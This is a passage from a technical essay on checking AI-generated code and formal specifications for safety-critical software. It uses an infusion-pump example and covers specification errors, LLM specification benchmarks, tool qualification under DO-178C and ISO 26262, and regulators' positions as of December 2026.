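Amilon and colleagues wrote 236 lines of functional contracts for the 88-line steering fluid module, 127 for the module itself and 109 for the outside functions it calls. At their pace of about two weeks per module, a program with 50 modules would take one engineer about two years. Contracts for shared functions can be partly reused, but the two modules used different versions of the truck's database, so the engineers had to adapt their formal model of the database.

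Much of the difficulty came from the requirements. The steering fluid module's documents were poor and relied on unstated company conventions, such as how to interpret a status field in the database. The engineers worked out the missing details by reading the existing code, which a new module wouldn't have.

Slides from Scania on Frama-C's website, from about 2019, list the need for expert knowledge, the large annotation effort and restrictions on how people write code among the drawbacks of deductive verification. Language models have probably reduced the annotation effort a lot since then. The restrictions may also be easier to accept, because a model can rewrite a function without pointers so that a programmer doesn't have to.

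Some requirements will stay hard to prove this way even if proofs come to take much less effort. A contract can state that the motor is off when the function returns, but not that this happens within 200 milliseconds. "Switch off when not in use" can't become a contract until somebody defines "in use". A proof that the program logged an alarm also doesn't guarantee that the entry will be there when the pump restarts after losing power, because `log_write()` may return after sending the entry to a memory chip that hasn't stored it yet.

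## How do you know a formal specification says what the documents say?

A proof that `on_air_detected` meets its contract is useful only if the contract matches the pump's documents. Nobody can prove that match, because a proof connects texts with exact mathematical meanings and prose has no agreed formal meaning. For example, "Log every alarm before it sounds" leaves open whether a repeating beep is one alarm or many, and whether an entry counts as logged when it reaches working memory or only when the memory chip has stored it. An engineer who turns the sentence into a formula settles these questions, sometimes without noticing.

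A single requirement can have many possible readings. In *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), three domain experts listed every reasonable formal reading they could think of for requirements from several real systems. They listed 64 for one medical ventilator requirement. Most engineers would never consider that many, but two engineers could easily choose different readings.

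### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example for the pump | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | After an air alarm, the log contains at least one entry | Yesterday's entry is enough, so a program that logs nothing new passes |
| Too strong | Each alarm has exactly one log entry | A correct program fails if it also logs repeats, which the logging standard allows |
| Wrong scope | While the pump is infusing, log every alarm before it sounds | Alarms during start-up need no entry |
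| Conflicting sources | Sound the alarm within one second, but write the log entry first, even if that takes two | No program can comply when the log is slow |
| Vacuous | Every alarm raised through the alarm manager is logged | A function that bypasses the alarm manager passes |

People usually notice when a specification is too strong, because the proof fails on good code. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier will prove that a program meets this specification even if the program ignores its input and returns an empty list.

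### A property that is true for the wrong reason

The vacuous example in the table looks like a sensible version of the logging rule. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, it could be written for the air detector like this:

`G (raised → F logged)`

`G` means "at every moment", and `F` means "now or at some later moment". `raised` is true when the air detector passes an alarm to the alarm manager, and `logged` is true when the log receives the entry for that alarm.

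The faulty function calls `sounder_on()` directly, so `raised` is never true. A rule of the form "if A happens, B must follow" can't be broken if A never happens. A model checker, a tool that checks such formulas against every possible run, would therefore report that the property holds, even though the pump would still sound its air alarm without logging it.

A vacuity check exposes the problem by replacing the right-hand side with something impossible:

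`G (raised → false)`

This formula means that the air detector never raises an alarm through the alarm manager. It should fail on a working pump, but it holds for the faulty one. The original property would therefore have held whatever came after the arrow, so its success provides no evidence about logging.

The vacuity check works here because the formula covers only the air detector. If `raised` meant an alarm from any component, the battery monitor's alarms would make `raised` true, and the check would pass even though the air detector still bypassed the manager. A project team should therefore run the check separately for each alarm source.

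A better specification starts from the sounder:

`G (sounding → logged_before)`

Here `logged_before` is true if the log already contains the entry for the alarm that is sounding. The faulty function breaks this rule as soon as it sounds the alarm, whichever route it uses.

Contracts can be vacuous too. Suppose one document says the motor is running when `on_air_detected` starts, another says it has already stopped, and an engineer copies both into the precondition. No call can satisfy both, so the verifier can prove anything about the function. Only if the project also verifies the sensor driver, which calls the function, would a failed proof reveal the mistake. A more direct check is to have the verifier try to prove a false statement from the precondition. If it succeeds, the precondition contradicts itself.

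### Requirements in controlled English

One way to reduce misreadings is to write requirements in a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one meaning. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes NASA's tool FRET, which uses such a language. Each sentence has up to six fields in a fixed order.

| Field | Pump example |
|---|---|
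| Scope | while infusing |
| Condition | upon air_detected |
| Component | the pump |
| Shall | shall |
| Timing | within 200 ticks |
| Response | satisfy motor_off |

FRET turns the sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules. Its developers tested these rules by comparing the formulas with the expected results on many example runs. FRET also shows an English explanation of the requirement and a diagram of when it applies. In a simulator, the engineer can change a signal, for example by changing when the motor stops, and see whether the requirement still holds.

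Small differences in wording still matter. According to Mendoza and colleagues, "upon" calls for a response when a condition first becomes true, while "whenever" calls for one every time it is true. If the sensor reports air in 50 readings in a row, "whenever" requires 50 responses instead of one. If the engineer leaves out the timing field, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a pump that stopped its motor an hour later would comply. The explanation and the simulator are meant to expose such mistakes, but someone has to look at them.

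Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers needed help at first but improved quickly because their requirements followed recurring patterns. FRET reliably translates controlled sentences into formulas, but a person still has to rewrite the original document as controlled sentences and can misread it while doing so.

### Choosing between readings

*nl2spec* (2023) presents a tool in which a language model translates requirements into temporal logic and a person corrects the result. The model splits a requirement into phrases and matches each one to a fragment of the formula. For the pump's logging rule, it might link "every alarm" to one fragment and "before it sounds" to another. A user who disagrees with one fragment can edit it without rewriting the whole formula. This makes errors easier to locate, but the user still has to understand temporal logic. Mendoza and colleagues also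 object that checking a formula can be as hard as writing one.

Their own tool, ARTEMIS, shows people examples instead. A language model proposes many versions of the requirement in controlled English, and the tool converts them to formulas. It then finds a short sequence of events that some of the formulas allow and others forbid, such as this one:

```
air detected
log: air
sounder on
sounder off
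sounder on        (no second entry)
```

By accepting this sequence, an engineer decides that a repeated beep needs no new entry. The tool then discards every formula that forbids the sequence. Each answer removes about half of the candidate formulas, so six answers could be enough to choose among 64. In the experiments, no requirement needed more than 11 examples, whereas an earlier tool needed up to 93.

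The researchers used a simulated user that always answered correctly. A real engineer who made one mistake would discard the right formula and might never see it again. The right formula also has to be among the candidates, so the researchers added the experts' versions. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to produce an acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements in up to 1,000 attempts. A newer model would probably miss fewer.

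Controlled English helped the model as well as the user. With Gemini, ARTEMIS produced an acceptable formula within ten attempts for 1.57 times as many requirements as the next best method. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) divide the work similarly in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, where a model breaks a requirement into a structured form and fixed rules turn that form into temporal logic.

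### Starting from unstructured documents

These tools start with a requirement that somebody has already found. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with plain descriptions of robots working with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracts individual requirements, removes those the formal model can't express, and translates the rest into queries for a verification tool. The researchers tested it on three scenarios, for which people had written 71 requirements and 72 queries.

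Extraction was the weakest stage. The model missed 28 of the 71 requirements (39%), often conditions for detecting failures or guaranteeing that a task would finish. In one scenario it left out the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue. It also added plausible rules that weren't in the text, such as a safe following distance.

In the translation stage, 69 of the 72 queries compiled, but only 25 matched the human version exactly. A language model judged another 31 to be equivalent, which gives the reported accuracy of 77.8%. This figure depends heavily on the judge, which approved all 25 of the non-matching queries in one scenario but only six of the 19 in the other two.

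The researchers gave each stage the correct human-written input, so the figure doesn't measure the success rate of the whole process either. If the stages ran one after another at their measured rates, only about 44% of the original requirements would end up as correct queries. For a safety-regulated project, missed requirements are worse than mistranslated ones because they leave no formula for a reviewer to inspect.

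*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that formal translations by language models usually had valid syntax but often had the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, 25% to 34% were semantically correct. The review covers the plans of AI agents, and that benchmark used a language for describing planning problems, so the numbers may not apply to contracts for C code. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

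Results for industrial requirements can be better. Req2Spec, a language-processing tool, correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch, according to a review by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) in *Working Document*.

### How faithful are specifications for code?

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write preconditions and postconditions for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The researchers then ran each specification on valid inputs and correct outputs, which it should accept, and on invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which it should reject. For example, if the task is to find the first place where a number occurs in a list, a specification that accepts any place where the number occurs is too weak, and a test case with a repeated number reveals the problem.

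Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every example for 78% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51%. Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. The researchers could check GPT-5.3 Codex's attempts at the program for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and it had solved 153 of them.

A coding agent that writes a specification after seeing the code may also copy the code's mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs, also from programming contests. Each model received a program and its requirement, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote an ACSL specification. Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. For a faulty program,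 a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

| Model | Faithful specifications for the 903 faulty programs | Faulty programs proved "correct" | Specification copied the fault | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26%) | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 (25%) | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 219 (24%) | 69 | 36 | 33 |

GPT-5.5's reported share of faithful specifications is probably too low. The automatic method couldn't classify 303 of the model's specifications, and in a sample of 50, people judged 15 faithful while the automatic method found seven. The models were also run with extended reasoning turned off.

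The false proofs matter more. GPT-5.5's specifications led to proofs for 25% of the correct programs and about 4% of the faulty ones. If half of a project's programs were faulty, about one in eight of the proved programs would be faulty. Most of GPT-5.5's false proofs came from specifications that copied the fault from the code. For the pump, such a specification would require the motor to be off and the sounder to be on, but would omit the log, as the code does.

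Hiding the code from the model avoids this but makes proofs harder. When the models were given only the requirement and the function's signature, the share of correct programs that Frama-C could prove fell from 18% to 9%, partly because the models couldn't write loop invariants for loops they hadn't been given. Wang and colleagues also had the model derive the expected behaviour from the requirement before giving it the code. This made almost no difference until they added rounds of repair, which raised the overall success rate on faulty programs from 25% to 29%. The model could still change the expected behaviour in the second step. It would probably be safer to finalise the preconditions and postconditions before giving the model the code, then let it add only the invariants.

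A high rate of successful proofs can therefore be misleading. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports success rates of 83% to 95% for ACSL annotations that models wrote for C programs. These rates measure how often the annotations could be proved, not whether they matched anyone's requirements.

### Ways to check a specification

No single check finds all five kinds of error.

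| Check | Pump example | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and vacuity | Search for a run that meets both the alarm deadline and the logging rule | Conflicts and rules that never apply |
| Accepted and rejected examples | Reject a run in which the sounder starts before the log entry | Rules that are too weak or too strong |
| Mutated code | Delete the log call and check that the proof fails | Rules that are too weak |
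| Translation back to prose | Compare "if an alarm goes through the manager, it is logged" with the logging standard | Wrong scope and missing conditions |
| Independent implementations | Compare what two programs do when the log is full | Situations the rules leave open |
| Review by domain experts | Decide when "detecting air" begins | Rules that don't match what safety requires |

A solver should check the requirements for consistency, because people and language models overlook conflicts between distant sentences. In one experiment that Beg and colleagues review, ChatGPT alone found about a third of the conflicts in a set of requirements, and combining it with a solver raised this to about 80%. The solver can compare only the rules it is given, so it will miss a conflict with the pump's hazard analysis if nobody has formalised that analysis.

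Examples need to include behaviour that the specification should reject. When Agarwal and colleagues used only examples that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to succeed on 77% of the problems, compared with 58% when they also used examples it should reject. Many of the rejected examples came from contestants trying to break one another's programs, and a project could similarly ask its testers to invent bad runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM generated Test Cases* (2026) notes that writing examples is tedious enough for people to skip, and tests whether language models can generate them from the requirements. A person should still confirm each example, since a model that misread the requirement would label its examples wrongly.

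Mutating the code checks the specification just as it checks a test suite. A more aggressive version is to have a model write the program that does the least while still satisfying the specification. For the pump's invariant `soundings <= entries`, that program never sounds an alarm. The proof is therefore worth little without a second rule requiring the alarm, though this isn't a fault in the logging rule.

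Amster and colleagues use two models for translation back to prose. The first is given only the formal specification and describes it in English. The second compares that description with the original requirement. In one example, a function should remove the first element of a list, but its contract describes removing the last. The requirement can't mislead the first model, which never receives it, and the model plainly describes the last element as missing.

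This method accepted 92% of faithful contracts written in the programming language Dafny and rejected 94% of unfaithful ones. A single model that saw the requirement and the contract together, with the same advice about what to look for, accepted 86% and rejected 92%. The method missed more mismatches when the first model was also given the requirement, which suggests that the blind translation matters. The strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well with a single prompt, so the advantage may disappear as models improve. The contracts were also short, and each had one self-contained requirement, whereas a contract for the pump has to combine rules from four documents.

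Comparing independent implementations can expose ambiguity in the documents even before anyone has written a formula. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends giving a specification to two engineers or two language models and checking whether the resulting programs behave the same way. If one pump program overwrites the oldest log entry when the log is full and the other drops the new one, the documents don't make clear which behavior is required. Matching behavior is weaker evidence that the documents are clear, because both programs may be based on the same misreading.

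Only people who know the machine and its hazards can decide whether a rule is the right one. Reading formulas by hand does find problems. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers reviewed its specifications and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated. But someone who knows how quickly an air bubble reaches a patient may not read temporal logic. They can still judge a sequence of events or a sentence in English, so the examples and back-translations are useful for this review as well as being checks themselves.

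### Does formalisation only move the problem?

A formal specification partly replaces the problem of checking the code against the documents with that of checking the formulas against them. Formal contracts can even be longer than the code, as they were for Scania's steering fluid module.

The gain is much larger for cross-cutting requirements. The rule `G (sounding → logged_before)` fits on one line, however many functions can sound an alarm. If a coding agent rewrites half the program, the prover can check the new version against the same rule, and people need to review the rule again only when the requirement changes.

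Stating a requirement precisely also forces people to make decisions they could postpone in prose. Nobody can define `logged_before` without deciding when an entry counts as logged. Trying to write NIO's password policy and its example as formulas would have immediately exposed the contradiction between them. Engineers can also check examples against a formula before any code exists, when the requirement is easiest to change.

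One mistake in a formula affects every program proved against it. If the formula starts the 200-millisecond clock at the wrong moment, every version of the pump can stop too late and still pass. A proof also doesn't fail when somebody edits the logging standard. The project therefore has to link each formula to the sentences it came from and have someone review the formula whenever one of those sentences changes.

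## What evidence about AI-generated code would an assessor accept?

Even if the pump's maker has proved the code and reviewed the formulas against the documents, it has to convince an outside assessor. Much of its evidence comes from tools, such as a test runner, a static analyser, a prover and perhaps a language model. The assessor will want to know what happens if one of these tools gives a wrong result, and whether anyone would notice.

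### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C, the aviation standard, allows a project to use almost any tool if someone verifies its output. The project has to qualify any tool it uses to skip, shorten or automate a required step if nobody verifies the output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence for five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The table shows what would apply if the pump ran Level A aircraft software.

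| How the project uses a language model | What a mistake could do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| It writes code that people review and test in full | Add a fault that the checks may catch | None |
| It writes code, and the project skips the review | Add a fault that stays in the product | TQL-1 |
| It comments on code that a person also reviews in full | Mislead the reviewer | None |
| It replaces the person's review | Miss a fault | TQL-5 |
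| It replaces the review and justifies dropping some tests | Miss a fault that those tests would have caught | TQL-4 |

TQL-1 requires about as much as Level A software does, including tool requirements, a design, trace links and thorough structural coverage. For TQL-5, the project mainly has to specify what the tool must do in that project and show that it does it. TQL-5 requires less evidence because a checker can miss a fault but can't add one.

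Part 8 of ISO 26262, the standard for cars, rates tools on two scales. A tool has impact TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. Its detection rating runs from TD1 to TD3, where TD1 means high confidence that the rest of the process would prevent or detect the malfunction and TD3 means low confidence. A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if it is rated TD2, and TCL3 if it is rated TD3. At either level, the project must qualify the tool, for example by validating it or evaluating how its maker developed it.

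### Trusting the generator or checking its output

If a code generator gets a fraction *f* of its functions wrong, and later checks miss a fraction *m* of those, the share of faulty functions in the finished product is *f* × *m*. If *f* is 5% and *m* is 10%, five functions in every 1,000 are still wrong. The project can qualify the generator, to show that *f* is very small, or leave it untrusted and verify everything it produces, to make *m* small. Both schemes allow this choice, although the standards prescribe activities instead of using these rates.

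Toolmakers have been able to qualify some generators that turn engineering diagrams into C because fixed rules determine the code for each diagram. A language model has no such rules to test. Nobody derived its weights from requirements, the same prompt can produce different programs, and the provider may replace the model during the project. It is also hard to write a requirement to qualify the model against, since "produces correct code for any request" can't be tested.

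*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs" and proposes instead tracking everything a model generates and recording whether someone has reviewed it. Seres's company, Astra Labs, sells software for this, but his reasoning follows from the standards. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the model as untrusted. In its system, a language model drafts Java code and formal tools check it, and the paper describes the resulting evidence as a step toward certification. Developers never have to read the formal models, which makes the system easier to use, but an assessor would want to know who had compared those models with the requirements.

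Leaving the generator untrusted works only for requirements that some check covers. If no test, proof or reviewer covers the pump's logging rule, *m* is 100% for that rule, no matter how thorough the other checks are.

The evidence also has to come from checks that can fail. Seres gives the example of a generated unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected temperature by calling the same function, so it always passes. A project that counted this test as verification would in effect be trusting the generator.

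### When a model does the checking

DO-178C allows a tool to do the work of an independent human reviewer, but a project that replaces human code review with review by a model would have to qualify the model at TQL-5 or above.

Qualifying a conventional checker is manageable. The project lists the forbidden constructs, runs the tool on files that contain them and confirms that it reports each one. A language model might have to report every function that sounds an alarm without logging it. The project could plant violations to estimate how often the model misses them, but real ones may differ, and DO-330 doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate. A model that finds only about half of the real faults, as in the Ethereum experiment, would fall far short of qualifying. Replacing the model with a new version would also require repeating the tests.

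A project can avoid having to qualify the model by keeping the full human review and using the model only as an additional check. This saves no required work, but it may find more faults. The project can also use conventional tools to check the model's output. If a language model writes a proof and a qualified prover checks it, the model needs no qualification.

### NVIDIA's requirement reviewers

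*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes how NVIDIA classified an AI reviewer under ISO 26262. The reviewer checks the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, but doesn't review code. It assesses whether the requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level ones.

It was built because thousands of documents and other records give tens of millions of pairs that might conflict. For example, 5,000 items form about 12.5 million pairs, and one person checking a pair a minute would need about 26,000 eight-hour days.

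The system has eight processing phases. Five are deterministic, two are mixed, and only the phase that analyses the requirements relies mainly on a language model. Engineers tune the system to miss as few defects as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. It can't edit the requirements, and a person makes every decision.

Di Miscio and Saracino give the reviewer TI2 because it could fail to report a defect. They also give it TD1 because they expect its design, the workflow around it and later activities to prevent or catch its errors. The expected result is TCL1, which would require no tool qualification. But NVIDIA may use the reviewer's findings only to support other evidence that the requirements are adequate.

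This is a sensible use of a language model, but TD1 is hard to justify for the pairs that nobody else will check. NVIDIA built the reviewer because people can't compare tens of millions of pairs, so human review can't catch its misses there. Later tests may not catch them either, since contradictions between documents are easy to miss in testing. The reviewer still helps with those pairs if the project treats any it doesn't flag as unreviewed. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency among the risks but publish no accuracy figures to show how much the reviewer misses.

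NVIDIA wants AI to eventually write requirements too, with AI reviewers checking them and people supervising both. The tool classification would then need to be reassessed, because the AI reviewer would be checking text that no human had written.

### What formal proof can replace

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows proof to replace some reviews and tests. A project can prove that source code meets its low-level requirements instead of having someone review it. Proof can also replace tests of the compiled program against those requirements, if the project analyses the compiled program directly or shows that the compiler preserved what was proved about the source. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

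The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, and the project must justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still needed, because a proof relies on a mathematical description of the processor. For the pump, a proof could replace the unit tests that check for a log entry, but not the timed test that the motor stops.

Structural coverage makes little sense when a proof has replaced the tests that would have exercised the code. DO-333 instead requires the project to show that:

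- the proofs cover each requirement completely
- the set of requirements is complete
- the code has no unintended data flows
- the code contains nothing unnecessary.

Completeness matters particularly for cross-cutting requirements. Engineers must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and state which conditions should lead to each output. For the pump, they would have to state when the sounder may sound, which gives them a reason to look for the logging rule, although their answer could still be incomplete.

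### Can generated code meet IEC 61508?

In July 2025, safety engineers on the System Safety mailing list, hosted by Bielefeld University, argued about whether code developed by a language model can satisfy safety standards. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote that the "quick answer" is "no". Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. He argued that even if a model's output stated that all of them had been met, no person would take that seriously. He thought the same applied to DO-178C and ISO 26262, and he knew of no provision in any of the three standards for code developed by a language model.

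Ellims (2025), in the same thread, pointed out that international regulations on brakes and steering require car makers to make specific development records available to licensing bodies. In a blog post, Analog Devices describes IEC 61508 as a systematic way of creating evidence and asks whether this will still be possible for AI-generated software.

The opposing view is that the standards apply to the evidence in the same way, whoever or whatever wrote the code. The clearest official statement of this view is in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which acknowledges that existing rules and guidance didn't anticipate AI but treats them as general enough to apply. Under the roadmap, companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

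Ladkin is right that code from a model doesn't comply by itself, but the same is true of code from a person who leaves no records. The project must produce the 50 documents, and his argument doesn't show that it couldn't do so for generated code. Engineers could write the safety requirements and the architecture, have a model write `on_air_detected`, and then produce the verification records themselves.

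IEC 61508 requires evidence about how the software was developed as well as about the finished code, because testing can't show that dangerous design faults are absent. For example, the people responsible must be competent for their tasks, and a model has no comparable record of training and experience. The project would therefore need to treat the model as a tool and assign each responsibility to a person.

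Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a project that uses a tool whose output can end up in the program should have evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, the project must have effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause. This seems to leave room for an untrusted language model, although the assessor would have to agree that the measures were effective.

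### Language models in assurance arguments

An assurance argument links the evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe. For the pump, the main claim might be that air can't reach the patient. Claims about the sensor, the software and the motor would support it, each backed by tests or proofs. An argument for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2025) therefore present language models as an inexpensive way to analyse such arguments.

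In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well the models performed. They concluded that none had shown the method to be effective.

Some of the tests were quizzes. In one, a model had to answer 13 factual questions about the notation for assurance arguments, such as whether a claim can have several sub-claims, and six questions that required it to generate something. The answers are in online manuals, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can judge an argument.

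Other tests compared a model's output with human work. In one, a model generated defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) for 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the human-written ones. But the published examples were older than the models, so they may have been in the training data. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real aircraft project needs.

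Graydon and Lehman also doubt that human supervision solves the problem. They say nobody knows how well people check a model's argument, which is a different task from writing one. The thinking is the hard part, and a fluent draft may tempt people to do less of it. Graydon and Lehman want experiments that test the whole process, including the people, and compare it with simpler aids such as checklists of common defeaters.

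Their criticism of the studies is convincing, but it dates from May 2025 and doesn't show that current models would fail better tests. Their description of models as replicating patterns without principles is less convincing now that agents write millions of lines of machine-checked proof.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, starts from the weaknesses of human work. He thinks engineers must currently justify using AI but may one day have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes people who produce good arguments despite struggling from those who produce them because they struggled. If engineers notice missing hazards because they struggle with the argument, a model that removes the struggle could make the argument worse.

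Kirilenko (2025), in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, proposes a narrower use in which conventional tools first establish the test and analysis results, and a model only summarises them, linking each statement to the raw evidence. Kirilenko works for the toolmaker Parasoft, but agrees that a qualified person must build and sign off the argument. For the pump, the links would make it easy to check that a test had passed, but they wouldn't show that a test for the door alarm was missing.

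### How much code can people review?

Both untrusted generators and unqualified reviewers depend on people, who may not have enough time. If an agent writes 10,000 lines in a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the review takes 33 hours. Keeping up with one agent would require at least four people reviewing full time.

Some evidence suggests that review is already a bottleneck in ordinary software. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) cites research by Farrag that associates AI coding with 91% longer review times, and with more proposed changes but no more delivered work. These figures don't show how many faults reviewers miss. Human judgment also varies, as the maintainers in METR's experiment showed.

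People may also be too trusting. In the System Safety thread, Jones cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, where people went to jail because others believed the computer's figures. He adds that language models leave things out as well as inventing them. An omission is harder for a tired reviewer to notice, because every line on the screen may be correct.

Kang proposes giving the riskiest changes the most human attention. His framework sorts coding tasks into three tiers by whether they affect a regulated function, how close they are to customers, whether the change is reversible and how sensitive the data is. He illustrates it with a fictional bank.

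| Tier | What people do | Example from the fictional bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve its release | Change the threshold for approving loans |
| 2 | Approve the release | Update the screen for mobile transfers |
| 3 | Step in if monitoring finds a problem | Add a field to an internal log |

Kang estimates, from a model rather than measurements, that this preserves 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. His central estimate is 91%, a weighted average that assumes 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 at 55%. If the tasks are equally large, however, the correct method is to average the time they take instead of their speed, which lowers the central estimate to 88% and the range to 78% to 96%.

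The saving would be much smaller on the pump, where most of the code can affect the patient. With 80% of tasks in Tier 1 and the rest in Tier 3, Kang's central speeds would give about 60% of full speed.

The tiers also depend on someone recognising which tasks are risky. Adding a field to a log is harmless at the bank, but on the pump it could slow `log_write()` and delay an alarm. Kang's procedure checks for dependencies on regulated functions, but only after other rules may already have assigned a tier. It also assigns customer-facing tasks to Tier 2 before checking whether the classification is uncertain, although the framework is supposed to put uncertain tasks in Tier 1. A safety project would do better to base the tiers on its hazard analysis and check for dependencies first.

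Kang suggests tracking how long reviewers spend and how often they change the code, to detect approvals that have become routine. Planting known faults to test the reviewers, as one would test a model auditor, would give stronger evidence. The project could then show the assessor what share of the faults its reviewers caught, though it would need to remove all of them before release.

### The rules in December 2026

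Most new rules about AI concern models that run inside a product, such as one that recognises a runway from a camera image, rather than models that write ordinary code. Models inside a product need different evidence because engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Participants in the mailing-list argument partly mixed up the two subjects. Chambers (2025), replying to Ladkin, was mostly worried about models replacing the control logic in cars.

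The FAA sets criteria for AI in aircraft project by project, and its roadmap encourages companies to start with less critical systems. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* cover the trustworthiness of AI used across aviation but don't mention tools that write code. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), EASA has proposed guidance on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, and the standards body EUROCAE was aiming to finish ED-324, a standard for AI in aviation, in December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

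The FAA doesn't appear to have a specific rule on AI-written code, so the existing software guidance applies. However, the agency's roadmap makes research on AI for software development, testing and traceability a high priority, and suggests that language models might eventually do this work with more assurance than people. The agency also expects that AI may one day review compliance reports. Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford* that in November 2026 the head of the FAA named certification projects as a possible use of AI by the agency.

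AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that an interim policy bars FAA staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The policy itself, the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services*, makes staff responsible for any content they generate with AI. It doesn't bind manufacturers, but an FAA engineer is unlikely to accept a model's approval as a manufacturer's main evidence.

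For industrial plant, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used to develop safety functions as well as AI inside them. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, but exida (2025), a safety consultancy, expected its content to become requirements in the next edition of IEC 61508. Ladkin described a separate and much more detailed document, ISO/IEC 22440, on neural networks inside safety systems.

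For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside the vehicle, but CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, notes that it doesn't define how that AI can reach an ASIL. A tool that writes or reviews ordinary code comes under the general tool rules in ISO 26262 Part 8, as in NVIDIA's classification. Those rules could change, because the draft revision of Part 8 went to ballot in October.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has no equivalent of the TQL or TCL grades. The quality standard ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality system, in proportion to the risk. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has included that standard in its own regulation since February 2026. These requirements don't specify how to validate a coding agent. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers AI inside the device rather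 than AI used to write its code.

Without a specific rule, a manufacturer can ask the assessor what they will accept before the work starts. DO-178C already requires the manufacturer to agree on a plan with the authority, including how it will use and qualify its tools. For the pump, a similar plan could state which model writes the code, which checks cover each of the four rules, and who is responsible when another model performs one of those checks.
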